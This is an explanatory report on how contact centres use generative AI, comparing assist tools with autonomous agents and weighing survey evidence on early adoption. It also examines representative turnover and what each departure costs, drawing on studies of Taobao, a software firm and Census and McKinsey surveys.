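# Generative AI in customer service: how firms use it and why contact centres adopted it early

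## How contact centres work and where generative AI enters

A contact centre handles customers' enquiries by phone, chat, email or message. Some firms run their own, while others pay an outsourcer to answer customers for them. The older name, "call centre", dates from when nearly every enquiry was a phone call. The industry calls the people who answer enquiries "agents", but vendors now also sell "AI agents", so "representative" is less confusing.

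Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing examples and produces new text, speech or images. Firms use it in customer service in two main ways. An assist tool suggests diagnoses or replies, and a human representative decides what to send. An autonomous system, which vendors call an "AI agent", talks directly to the customer and may act on the account, for instance by issuing a refund.

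### From the first message to the rating

Suppose a shopper's order page shows a parcel as delivered, but nothing has arrived. If she phones, a recorded menu asks her to press one for orders or two for payments. If she writes, she probably meets a rule-based chatbot, a program that follows prewritten instructions. It does the same sorting with buttons or keywords. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main online marketplace, before a trial of an autonomous system in August 2024. The chatbot classified each issue and passed those it could not resolve to a representative.

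Simple requests can end at that first step, but she disputes the tracking status itself, so she joins a queue until a representative is free. He checks her order, address and any earlier conversations, then consults a written procedure. At Taobao these procedures are decision trees, with set replies and recommended actions for each common situation. For a missing parcel, the first question might be whether the courier took a photograph at the door. If so, the representative asks the customer whether she recognises the place. If there is no photograph, he opens a claim and tells her when to expect a refund. He may be handling several chats at once, so she may have to wait while he helps other customers.

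If the procedure does not fit, or she loses patience and asks for a manager, he passes the chat to a supervisor. Contact centres call this an escalation, and use the same word when software passes a customer to a human. Otherwise he resolves the problem and closes the chat, and Taobao asks her to rate the service from one to five. Of the 680,676 chats that Wang and colleagues analysed, 17% received a rating, and the average was 3.57.

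Contacts vary in length and in how easily they can be charted. The average Taobao chat lasted 462 seconds, a little under eight minutes. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies an American company that sells business software to small firms, where a support chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* describes the job as providing "basic or scripted information in response to routine inquiries". That description fits a parcel query, where the work is close to reading out an answer, better than a software fault that the agent has to diagnose.

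An assist tool enters this path at the representative's screen, while he looks things up and writes replies. An autonomous system enters earlier, in place of the older chatbot, and can handle the contact until it closes. During Alibaba's August 2024 trial, fewer than one in ten chats were eligible for its autonomous system. These chats were all about standard issues, and a designated worker supervised each one and could take it over.

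### How managers measure the work

Handle time is how long one contact takes from start to finish. First-contact resolution is the share of issues settled in the first contact. A repeat contact, which some researchers call a "retrial", occurs when a customer comes back about the same issue within a set number of days. Taobao uses a seven-day window, and 43% of chats there led to another contact within it, so a closed chat is weak evidence that the problem was solved. The customer rating is the score a customer gives afterwards. Turnover, the last of the usual measures, is the number of representatives who leave in a year as a share of the average number employed, and it is high in contact centres.

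Firms use different mixes of performance measures. The software company in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked average handle time and a resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the representative solved the issue. To measure customer satisfaction, it surveyed a random selection of customers and calculated a net promoter score, the percentage who would recommend the representative minus the percentage who would not.

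These measures conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 customers write in about a billing error. Representatives spend ten minutes on each contact and settle 90 cases the first time. The other 10 customers write in again, and the second contact settles their cases. That makes 110 contacts and 1,100 minutes of work. A manager then presses for speed, and handle time falls to eight minutes. The representatives skip a question or two, and 40 customers come back, so the centre handles 140 contacts in 1,120 minutes. Handle time is 20% shorter, but the centre is doing slightly more work, first-contact resolution has dropped from 90% to 60%, and 40 people have had to explain their problem twice. Hurrying would have saved time if no more than 37 customers had returned, but a manager who watches only handle time will not see the repeat contacts.

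Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that the best representatives often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis. This takes longer at first, but it keeps them from working on the wrong problem. Handling several chats at once also involves a trade-off. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which it raised the number of customers served, while replies slowed and quality fell.

Pay schemes reflect the tension between speed and quality. At Taobao, a representative's base pay rises with the number of chats resolved and is multiplied by a coefficient for service quality. The software company typically paid an hourly wage plus bonuses, mostly for chats per hour and resolution rate. Its managers said these bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. Both firms reward speed and quality together, presumably because rewarding speed alone would encourage hurried work. A trial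 of generative AI also needs to measure both, because a shorter handle time means little without data on repeat contacts and ratings.

### Who answers

Most customer service representatives in the United States work outside the specialist outsourcing industry, probably for the firm whose customers they serve. In its profile *Customer Service Representatives*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their number at 2,666,000 in 2025 and projects a 5% fall by 2035. Only 8% work in business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres. The occupation extends slightly beyond contact centres, since some representatives also deal with customers in person.

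The number of customer service representatives in the US has been shrinking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers counted 2,858,710 in May 2023. In the year to May 2025 the total fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, to roughly 2.6 million, according to a report on the same survey in the Daily Herald, an American newspaper. Specialist call-centre firms have also lost staff, going from 285,600 workers in November 2025 to a preliminary 269,600 in October 2026, according to the bureau's payroll figures. Those figures appear to leave out supervisors. Staffing rose every month from July to October 2026, probably ahead of the holiday season, so part of the difference from November 2025 may be seasonal. These totals don't distinguish the effect of AI from that of offshoring or weak demand.

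Offshoring means moving work to another country, usually one with lower wages. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes those two countries as the world's outsourcing giants, with millions of employees between them, though not all work in customer service. The software company employed some support representatives directly and others through subcontractors, and 89% of those in the study worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. Representatives did much the same job in every location. The company's customers were American, and many people in offices that serve Americans work through the night.

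Recent industry figures for contact-centre and outsourcing employment in the Philippines are much higher than older government ones. Quiambao (2026) reports trade association figures of 1.62 million full-time contact-centre workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, with 1.73 million projected for 2026. The wider outsourcing and IT-services industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in US$40 billion, according to The Straits Times (2026). The Philippine Statistics Authority (2023) counted only 849,058 workers in that wider industry in 2021, and The Manila Times (2025) reported from the authority's next survey that employment grew by 0.7% in 2022.

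Growth cannot explain that gap, because the industry would have had to expand by about 30% a year to reach 1.9 million by 2025, and the growth reported for 2025 was 3.7%. The association and the statistics office must be counting different sets of firms or workers. An earlier official survey also gave a much lower figure than the association's, with the Philippine Statistics Authority finding 651,733 people in call centres and related activities in 2019. The figure of 1.68 million is best read as the high end. The association's upward trend is still useful because its figures are comparable from year to year, and it is the opposite of the American trend.

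The Straits Times mentions American efforts to bring call centres onshore, including the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator. Even the prospect of such rules could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines, which would make the effect of AI on jobs there harder to isolate.

Taobao's representatives are independent gig workers who answer from home, on a phone or computer, for piece-rate pay. Taobao had about 38,000 of them in 2024, and on the busiest shopping days the system handled up to a million chats.

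### Phone menus, scripted chatbots and language models

Contact centres used automation such as phone menus and scripted chatbots long before generative AI. These are conventional programs, in which people write every question, branch and reply in advance. Some later chatbots learned from examples to recognise what a customer wanted, but they still answered with text people had prepared.

In the missing parcel example, if the shopper types "where is my parcel", a keyword rule matches the word "parcel" and returns the tracking status, "delivered", which she already knew. If she adds that the courier claims to have left it with a neighbour, and that the flat next door has been empty since spring, no rule fits, so the program offers her the same buttons again or sends her to the queue. Its developers could add branches for neighbours and empty flats, but customers describe their problems in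 more ways than anyone can list.

A language model is a different kind of program. Its training consists of predicting the next word in a text from the words before it, over an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. After each guess the training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, so that the right word becomes a little more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, which is why the collection can be so large. Words that often occur together, such as "yellow" and "banana", leave a trace in the parameters, and over enough text so do grammar, many facts and the conventions of polite correspondence. To write a reply, the model predicts one word, adds it to the text, predicts the next, and carries on until the reply is complete. (Strictly, the units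 are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.)

A language model assigns a weight to each word based on all the text it has been given, so a detail from the customer's first message can shape the tenth reply, whereas a phone menu keeps track only of the caller's place in the menu. A firm can also fine-tune a general model for one purpose by training it further on examples of the work or on human rankings of the model's answers.

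Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate how generative AI differs from older software with the example of an email refusing an employee a raise. A model will probably draft something professional and conciliatory, although no programmer has told it which tone suits the occasion or what "conciliatory" means. Economists call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully write down as rules. Good representatives rely on it constantly to judge when to ask one more question or how to calm someone who has waited an hour.

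The main weakness of generated replies is that nobody writes or checks them in advance, and language models sometimes produce false statements without warning. A scripted chatbot can frustrate customers, but it will not make up a refund policy. A model also has no access to the shopper's order unless the firm connects it to her record. A representative using an assist tool reads each suggestion and can discard it before the customer sees it, but an autonomous system replies directly to the customer, so any human check comes later.

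Contact centres have a reputation for adopting generative AI early. The software company gave its representatives their assist tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public. But one firm's example doesn't show whether contact centres as a group adopted generative AI sooner than other industries, or sooner than other departments of the same firms. If they did, the reason could be that representatives leave often and are costly to train, that support conversations suit language models, or something else. Another question is what happened to speed, quality, costs and jobs at the firms that adopted it.

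## Which industries and business functions use AI most

"Early adopter" can mean four things, and the evidence on contact centres differs for each. An industry adopts early if its firms use AI sooner than firms in other industries. A business function, such as marketing, IT or customer service, exists in many industries, and it adopts early if it gets AI before other departments in the same firms. An occupation adopts early if its members use AI in their work, whether or not their employers planned it. "Early" may also just refer to a date, as with the 2020 assist tool at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

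Contact centres are mostly a business function rather than an industry, since few American customer service representatives work for specialist outsourcers. The best official statistics sort firms by industry, which makes it hard to test whether contact centres adopted AI early. Statistics by function are scarcer, and many come from companies that sell AI or advise on it.

### Industries

The main official source on AI use by US businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and sends a questionnaire to roughly 200,000 of them every two weeks. Since autumn 2023 it has also asked whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks.

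The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms had used AI, based on the survey round that ended on 3 May 2026. The rate was 39.7% in Information, which covers software, telecoms, publishing and broadcasting, and 33.9% in Finance and Insurance. It was about 14% in Retail Trade, where firms expected it to reach only about 17% within six months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer.

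Professional services, such as law, accounting and consulting, are among the leading users of AI. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), a review of the same survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that nearly four in ten of these firms used AI, with education close behind. Fewer than one in ten firms used it in agriculture, transport, construction, or accommodation and food. The largest listed companies show a similar split. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that adoption has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, rising very fast in technology and slowly, but at an increasing pace, in other sectors. Overall adoption in the European Union is close to the American level. Eurostat's survey of enterprises found that 20% used AI in 2025, up from 8% in 2023, with Denmark highest at 42%.

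It is hard to infer anything about contact centres from this ranking. Online shops answer many questions about parcels and refunds, yet retail is below the national average, perhaps because most retailers are small and serve customers in person. The rates for information and finance may partly reflect the large contact centres run by telephone companies, banks and insurers, but these industries also employ many programmers and analysts, and an industry's rate doesn't show which departments use AI.

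*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), compares AI adoption in five large industries and finds that professional services and finance stand out, at about 33% and 30% at the end of 2025. These two also have the highest output per employee of the service industries compared. Allen takes this as a hint that early use may lean towards analytical work and away from "commoditized services". Much contact-centre work is closer to the commoditised end because it relies on scripts and set replies, which gives a reason to doubt that contact centres use AI most. However, the note compares only whole industries, and a bank's contact centre counts as finance.

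The Census survey is too coarse to give a figure for outsourced call centres. Its finest industrial breakdown is the subsector, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and outsourced call centres share the administrative and support services subsector with temping agencies, travel agents, security guards and office cleaners. A rate for that whole group would not be a useful guide to call centres, and it would leave out the contact centres that other firms run for themselves.

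### Functions in the Census survey

Between November 2025 and early 2026, the Census Bureau added extra questions about AI to its survey. One question asked businesses which of 15 business functions, including customer service, they had used AI in. About 117,000 businesses replied.

Bonney and colleagues report that, among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Use is least common in distribution, production and sourcing. Customer service is in neither group, so it ranks fourth at best, with a share of no more than 41%. Because 57% of firms that use AI have it in three functions or fewer, a typical adopter leaves out most of its departments, and is more likely to leave out customer service than marketing.

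These percentages cover only firms that use AI. Garcia Luna reports that about 15% of all firms use AI for sales and marketing, which is more than the other figures imply, since 52% of the 18% of firms that reported using AI during the supplement is about 9%. The difference is probably due to the time periods the questions cover. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, prints the wording of both questions. The general one covers the last two weeks, while the one about functions covers the last six months. A shop that used AI once, a month before the survey, to write an advertisement may therefore count as a marketing user but not as a current user.

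A bigger problem with using this ranking to judge contact centres is that many firms don't have one. By Allen's figures, about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. In a café or a two-person plumbing business, the owner answers the phone. But nearly every firm has something to sell, and an owner who asks ChatGPT for a flyer can tick "sales and marketing". If each firm counts once, customer service would rank below marketing even if every contact centre in the country used AI. A share weighted by employment would be a fairer test, because a bank with 50,000 staff would count for far more than a café. The share among firms that have a contact centre would be fairer still.

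Customer service seemed to rank higher in an earlier supplement, from the winter of 2023–24. Fortune (2024) listed marketing tasks and customer service chatbots among the most common uses of AI. Adoption was much lower then, ranging from 1.4% of firms in construction and agriculture to 18.1% in information technology. But the draft questionnaire, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, asked about technologies and applications, from machine learning to biometrics, rather than business functions. One option was "virtual agents or chat bots", which a firm could have ticked for a chatbot that answers its own staff's questions about holiday allowance.

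The Census Bureau has since replaced the mixed list with two questions, one about AI techniques and one about functions, to make the concepts clearer (*Non-Substantive Change Request*, 2025). Chatbots ranked near the top in 2024 and customer service ranked outside the top three in 2026, but because these results come from different questions, they don't show that AI use in customer service declined relative to other functions.

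### The 2021 claim about customer service

In a 2023 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues described customer service as an industry with "one of the highest rates of AI adoption". They cited a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 22% of the businesses that reported using AI used it in their customer service centres.

McKinsey surveyed 1,843 people online between 18 May and 29 June 2021 for *The state of AI in 2021* (2021), and 1,013 of them said their organisations had adopted AI in at least one function. McKinsey asked those 1,013 which of 39 uses of AI their organisations had adopted. The most common was optimising service operations, at 27%, followed by contact-centre automation and AI-based enhancements of products, both at 22%.

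McKinsey found that 56% of all respondents worked for organisations that had adopted AI, and 22% of that group reported automating contact centres, so about 12% of all respondents worked somewhere with an automated contact centre of some kind. This does not show that most contact centres used AI, or even that many did. The survey also ranked uses of AI across all industries, so it cannot support a claim about customer service as an industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use such a claim only as background, and their productivity results don't depend on it.

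The technology in 2021 was also different. McKinsey counted any use of machine learning, computer vision or natural-language processing, and ChatGPT was not released until more than a year later. "Automation" in a contact centre probably meant speech recognition, message sorting or an older kind of chatbot. The software company's assist tool, which used an early language model, would have been unusual.

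In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), contact-centre automation slipped to seventh on the list of uses, while customer service analytics, the use of software to study service data, rose to third. Uses in the middle of such a list can be only a point or two apart, so the slip may be partly noise. Still, more firms used AI to analyse customer contacts than to automate them, the reverse of 2021. McKinsey classified analytics under marketing and sales, so a count of "service operations" leaves it out.

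### AI agents by function since 2025

McKinsey's later surveys ask about AI agents, which the firm defines as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. In the summer of 2025, no more than 10% of respondents in each business function said their organisations were "scaling" agents, meaning they had gone beyond experiments and pilots (McKinsey, 2025).

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, repeated the exercise with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Here is the share whose organisations were scaling agents in each function, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a summary in the trade press, lists it:

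| Function | Scaling AI agents |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Service operations | 9% |
| Product or service development | 9% |
| Marketing and sales | 8% |
| Human resources | 7% |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 5% |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 5% |
| Supply chain or inventory management | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

The table puts service operations in a leading group of five or six functions, well ahead of manufacturing. They share fourth place out of eleven, but the order within that group is not very reliable. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error on a result of 9% would be about 1.4 points either way. McKinsey's respondents agreed to answer a consultancy's survey, so they are not a random sample, and 36% of them work for organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue.

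The 9% figure covers service operations, not only contact centres. In the 2021 edition, McKinsey described service operations as work such as field services, customer care and the back office. An insurer whose agents process claims forms would therefore count the same as one whose agents talk to policyholders.

Differences between industries are also evidence against a special role for customer contact. Tinkoff and colleagues report that technology companies most often use AI agents to write software, while advanced manufacturers use them in supply chains and production. Consumer goods and retail organisations receive many customer enquiries, but they most often use agents in marketing and sales. Each industry seems to start with the work that matters most to its revenue or costs.

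Nearly all the growth between the two surveys came from large organisations. Among those with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40%, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Large firms are also the most likely to run big contact centres, so these figures are consistent with rapid change there, but McKinsey does not break down its results by function and size together.

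### Why estimates run from 18% to 78%

Surveys of AI use give such different figures that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Allen compared three American surveys from late 2025. The Census survey covers firms. In the Real-Time Population Survey, individuals report their own use of generative AI, and in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, senior executives answer the questions. The table also includes a second result from the Census survey, reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

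| Survey | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Firms that use AI, each firm counting once | 18% |
| Census survey | The same, with each firm counting in proportion to its staff | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

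Weighting explains part of the spread. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms and employ 56.2% of firms' workers. If all of them used AI and no other firms did, a firm-weighted survey would correctly report 0.9% adoption, and an employment-weighted survey would correctly report 56.2%. Large firms do use AI more, so employment-weighted figures are higher than firm-weighted ones. Allen thinks the mix of firms in each sample and the unit each survey counts are probably the main reasons for the spread.

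Weighting explains only part of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. Weighting the Census figure by employment instead of by firm raises it from 18% to 32%, which is still 46 points lower, even though both figures now estimate the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Even in the spring of 2026, only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees told the bureau that they used AI.

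Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and how they interpret the question. An executive may know of projects that the person filling in a government form has never heard of, and about 10% to 11% of Census respondents choose "do not know". Executives may also feel pressure to claim that their firms use AI, now that investors and boards expect it. Allen suspects that some Census respondents still think the question asks about substantial use, so they leave out minor uses such as a colleague occasionally drafting an email with ChatGPT. Workers sometimes use AI on their own in firms that have not adopted it, which further complicates the comparison.

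A further weakness is that only about 10% of the businesses that received the Census supplement replied. Weighting can correct for a low response from builders, for example, but not for differences between the builders who replied and those who did not. Firms with no interest in AI may have ignored the form, which would inflate the estimate of AI use. Busy, fast-growing firms, which are more likely to use AI, may also have ignored it, which would lower the estimate.

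Wording has the clearest effect, because the Census Bureau changed its question partway through the series. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since November it has asked about AI in any business function. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reports that the rate rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old wording, and was 17.3% two months later under the new wording. Allen found that the change added 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, more than doubling the rate there, and 10.6 points in professional services. Poleg, who charts the data up to August 2026, therefore keeps the two wordings as separate series.

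The Census Bureau's old question probably missed some AI use in customer service. Goldschlag compares a hypothetical business that needs AI to make its product with one that uses it only to automate customer service. Only the first would clearly have answered yes. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes a Census document on the bureau's interviews with businesses, in which respondents who had said no turned out, on further discussion, to use AI for hiring, accounting or project management. The bureau did include "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, so some firms with chatbots may have said yes. Either way, the series before November 2025 can't show whether service departments started using AI sooner than others.

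Ramp, a company that handles business spending, estimates AI use from what firms pay for. By this measure, 46.6% of businesses used AI in December 2025, more than twice the official rate. Payment records are less prone to memory errors than survey answers, but Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who are unlikely to resemble American businesses as a whole, and miss free tools.

### Surveys of contact centres

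Surveys that ask directly about customer service produce much higher figures, and most come from firms with something to gain. In May 2021, *71% of contact centers use AI today* (Hanson, 2021) promoted a report by Observe.AI, which sells AI software to contact centres and employed Hanson in marketing. McKinsey ran its survey in the same weeks, and its figure of 22% of adopters equals about 12% of all respondents.

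The two results are less contradictory than they look. Observe.AI surveyed contact centres, while many of McKinsey's respondents may work for firms that have none. That would explain the whole gap only if about one in six organisations in McKinsey's sample had a contact centre, which seems low for a group with so many large companies. Much of the AI that Observe.AI counted was probably used for tasks other than automating contacts, such as transcribing calls or scoring them for quality. Observe.AI's own business is in this area, and its report discusses analytics at length.

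Survey estimates of AI use can depend heavily on what respondents call AI. Roland Berger's *AI in customer service from hype to measurable value* reports that the share of organisations using AI in customer service fell from 95% to 54% in a year. It is unlikely that so many service departments switched off their systems. The consultancy attributes the fall to managers understanding more precisely what AI in customer service means. That is plausible, although a firm that sells advice on the subject has an interest in reporting clearer understanding rather than a loss of faith, and a change in the sample may also have contributed. If the explanation is right, at least two-fifths of the organisations in the earlier survey were counting something they would no longer call AI.

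The analyst firm Metrigy found that 81.5% of the companies it studied use AI in IT and 77.1% use it in customer service or the contact centre, the two highest shares of any department. Nearly every company in the study uses AI in some way, so the sample is far from typical and the percentages are a poor guide to other companies. The ranking is more useful, and it is the strongest evidence that customer service is near the top in firms that already use AI.

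Metrigy's list of the leading uses also includes workforce management, which in a contact centre means forecasting call volumes and scheduling staff to match. A centre can therefore truthfully report that it uses AI even if no customer, and perhaps no representative, ever interacts with it. Surveys rarely separate this use from software that writes replies, so even an accurate figure for "AI in contact centres" overstates the use of assist tools and autonomous systems.

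Occupational studies examine work rather than firms. According to PPC Land, Microsoft researchers who examined 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant ranked customer service representatives among the occupations in which AI could help most. The ranking measures how much AI could help representatives, not how many of them use it.

### How early contact centres were

Contact centres adopted AI early, but the evidence is stronger for older AI than for generative AI. In 2021, when the software recognised speech and sorted messages, contact-centre automation was one of the three most common uses of AI in business. The software company's 2020 tool is a well-documented early example of generative AI, but no survey records which business function used a language model first.

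Contact centres are not the leading users of AI now. IT is ahead of customer service in the Census supplement, Metrigy's study and McKinsey's count of AI agents, though McKinsey's figure covers service operations as a whole. Marketing is far ahead of customer service among American firms in general, partly because the figures include small businesses without contact centres. Customer service is still one of the more common functions in which firms use AI, especially large companies, and it would probably rank higher if statisticians counted only firms with a contact centre.

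Official figures do not report customer service as a separate industry, so there is no statistical support for the claim that it adopted AI early as an industry. Explanations such as high staff turnover, or a good match between support conversations and language models, therefore have to address a narrower question: why many large firms chose the contact centre, from among several departments, as one of the first places to try AI.

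## What staff turnover and training cost a contact centre

The usual explanation for why firms brought AI into their contact centres starts with staff turnover and training. Representatives leave often and newcomers take months to learn the job, so software that speeds up learning or covers for someone who has left may help a firm more there than elsewhere. How well this explains adoption depends on how many representatives leave each year and what each departure costs. Trade articles usually put turnover at 30 to 45% a year and the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 per leaver, but it is often hard to find out who produced these figures and what they include.

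### How many people leave

Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, puts contact-centre turnover at 40% to 45% a year, "as high as three times the rate of most other industries", and attributes both claims to Insignia Resources, a staffing firm. Enterprise Connect's *Contact Center Tech Keeps Improving. So Why do Agents Keep Leaving?* (2026) repeats Insignia's range and adds a survey by ICMI, an industry body, in which more than four in ten organisations reported turnover above 50%. The software vendor Sharpen, in *What is the Cost of Employee Turnover in Your Contact Center?*, calls 45% "industry-standard". Neither staffing firms nor vendors are neutral sources, because staffing firms earn money when clients replace workers and vendors sell software meant to retain them.

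Academic surveys give lower figures. *The U.S. Call Center Industry 2004* (Batt, Doellgast and Kwon, 2004) reports average turnover of 33%, based on a survey of managers at 472 American centres. Turnover was 51% at outsourcers, 47% in retail and 26% in telecommunications. *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007), which covers almost 2,500 centres in 17 countries, reports median turnover of 20%, ranging from 4% in Austria to 40% in India. The median for Canada, Ireland, the UK and the US together was 25%.

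These two surveys are probably the source of some figures that still circulate. Contact Center Pipeline's *Turnover But Not the Good Kind* cites the global report for average turnover of "25% to 33%" in North America, which looks like a blend of the 25% from one survey and the 33% from the other. Contact Center Pipeline's *The Hard, Hidden Costs of Attrition* compares the 33% with 42% in 2022 and concludes that the problem is getting worse. Turnover may be rising, but two surveys with different samples are weak evidence of a trend. Similar estimates also predate the supposed rise. Batt and colleagues noted in 2004 that industry analysts put turnover at 30 to 50%, and Personnel Today's *High costs as call centre staff turnover rates rise* (2001) quotes British consultants who put it at up to 30%.

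The global median probably understates turnover at a typical representative's centre, because it isn't weighted by the number of staff at each centre. Outsourcers ran a third of the centres in the survey but employed 56% of the staff, and their turnover was higher, at 25% against 19% for centres that firms ran themselves. The survey also dates from 2003–2006, according to Batt, Holman and Holtgrewe's *The Globalization of Service Work* (2009). More recently, TelcoNews Australia's *How AI can help you cut staff churn in the contact centre* (2025) cites an industry study that found turnover of about 43% in Australian centres with 500 seats or more. So 40% is believable for a large centre today, though not for every centre.

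Some academic work also uses consultancy figures. In *Voice AI in Firms*, a hiring experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) cite a McKinsey report for the estimate that up to 60% of American call-centre workers leave each year.

Official statistics make contact centres look less unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of job openings and turnover counts quits, layoffs, dismissals and retirements, but has no separate rate for call centres. In 2024, departures were roughly 40% of average employment across the American economy and more than 60% in hotels and restaurants. Seasonal and very short jobs raise these averages, and Insignia may have compared contact centres only with office work. Even so, a rate of 40 to 45% is close to the national average, not three times as high.

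### Why they leave

In the 2004 survey, about 15% of staff quit each year, which was less than half of total turnover, and centres dismissed or laid off another 11.6%. Outsourced and retail centres dismissed or laid off about a fifth of their workers in a year.

*Making Call Center Jobs Better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) reports on a survey of American call centre representatives' working conditions, using 2,100 replies from members of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union. About 70% thought managers used electronic monitoring mainly to discipline them, over 70% found their schedules inflexible, and close to half considered their pay unfair. Around 80% said customers often blamed them for things beyond their control. Of those who reported very high stress, 44% planned to look for a new job, compared with 8% of those who reported low stress.

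Only about 5% of the union's members at these employers replied, and the unhappiest may have been more likely to do so. The link between stress and leaving could also run both ways, since someone who has decided to go may find the job harder to bear. But Holman and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries in managers' answers. Typical turnover was 9% in centres where representatives had a lot of discretion and little monitoring, and 36% where they had little discretion and a lot of monitoring.

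Working hours matter too. *Nearly One-Third of Contact Centre Agents Plan to Quit* summarises a survey of 1,000 representatives by the software company Verint, in which 90% called flexible schedules a key consideration when choosing an employer. Applicants for the Philippine jobs that Jabarian and Henkel studied had to accept changing shifts, and serving American customers often means working at night. Call centres there pay well by local standards for the skills they require, yet Jabarian and Henkel cite suggestions that turnover is about as high as in the US, so pay is not the whole explanation.

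Bad managers are another common explanation for turnover. Contact Center Pipeline's *The Retention Connection* lists conflict with supervisors first among its reasons for leaving, but it relies on surveys of employees in general. In the American union survey, 68% of representatives said their supervisor treated them with respect. Representatives complained more about targets, schedules and monitoring.

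AI could make these conditions better or worse. The Australian column argues that chatbots remove the dull questions that drive staff away. *The Retention Connection* expects self-service to take the easy requests and leave representatives with more demanding and emotional ones. Neither article measures the effect, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how an assist tool affected turnover at one firm.

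### What one departure costs

When a representative leaves, the firm pays to advertise the job, interview applicants, check their backgrounds and set up accounts and equipment. It then pays both the newcomer and a trainer during initial training, which averaged 4.2 weeks overall and 2.4 weeks at outsourcers in the 2004 American survey. Afterwards, a supervisor or an experienced colleague spends time coaching the newcomer, who works more slowly and makes more mistakes than experienced staff. Economists would count all of this as a cost of turnover, but an accounts department may record only the recruitment bill and the trainer's wages.

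Managers in that survey put the cost of recruiting, screening and training at $4,300 per person, ranging from $3,000 at outsourced and retail centres to $6,000 at those serving large businesses or providing IT support. American prices have risen by about three-quarters since then, so $4,300 is equivalent to roughly $7,500 today. This figure excludes the lower productivity of new staff. Holman and colleagues estimated both costs. Recruitment and training came to 16% of a representative's yearly pay, or about two months' wages. Managers said newcomers took 11.5 weeks to become proficient. If they are half as productive for those three months, the firm loses another month and a half of pay, bringing the total to three to four months' pay.

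| Estimate | Place and date | Cost per leaver | Includes slower work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Sky, in Personnel Today | UK, 2001 | £2,224 | No |
| Batt and colleagues | US, 2004 | $4,300 | No |
| Holman and colleagues | 17 countries, 2003–2006 | 16% of yearly pay | No |
| Holman and colleagues | 17 countries, 2003–2006 | Three to four months' pay | Yes |
| Industry association, in TelcoNews Australia | Australia, 2025 | A$21,561, about 32% of yearly pay | Not stated |
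| Verint, in Enterprise Connect | 2026 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Insignia, in Enterprise Connect | 2026 | Up to $46,000 | Yes |

For a representative who earns $40,000 a year, three to four months' pay is $10,000 to $13,300, so the lower part of the popular range is reasonable, provided it includes slower work. The Australian figure is also close to a third of yearly pay. Insignia's $46,000 is much harder to believe. Enterprise Connect also reports that more than half of representatives earn less than $50,000, so replacing one of them would cost about a year's wages.

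High estimates often come from applying a general rule about turnover to a salary. Hasenoehrl, in an article for the polling company Gallup, uses a range of 30% to 176% of annual salary for each vacancy. For a $40,000 job, that is $12,000 to $70,400, which is too wide a range to guide a manager's decision. Enterprise Connect estimates that a centre with 1,000 representatives loses about $6.2 million a year, by applying Verint's $20,000 figure to 31% of them. But 31% is the share of representatives who told Verint they were likely to quit within six months. Some of them will stay, and others who expected to stay will leave.

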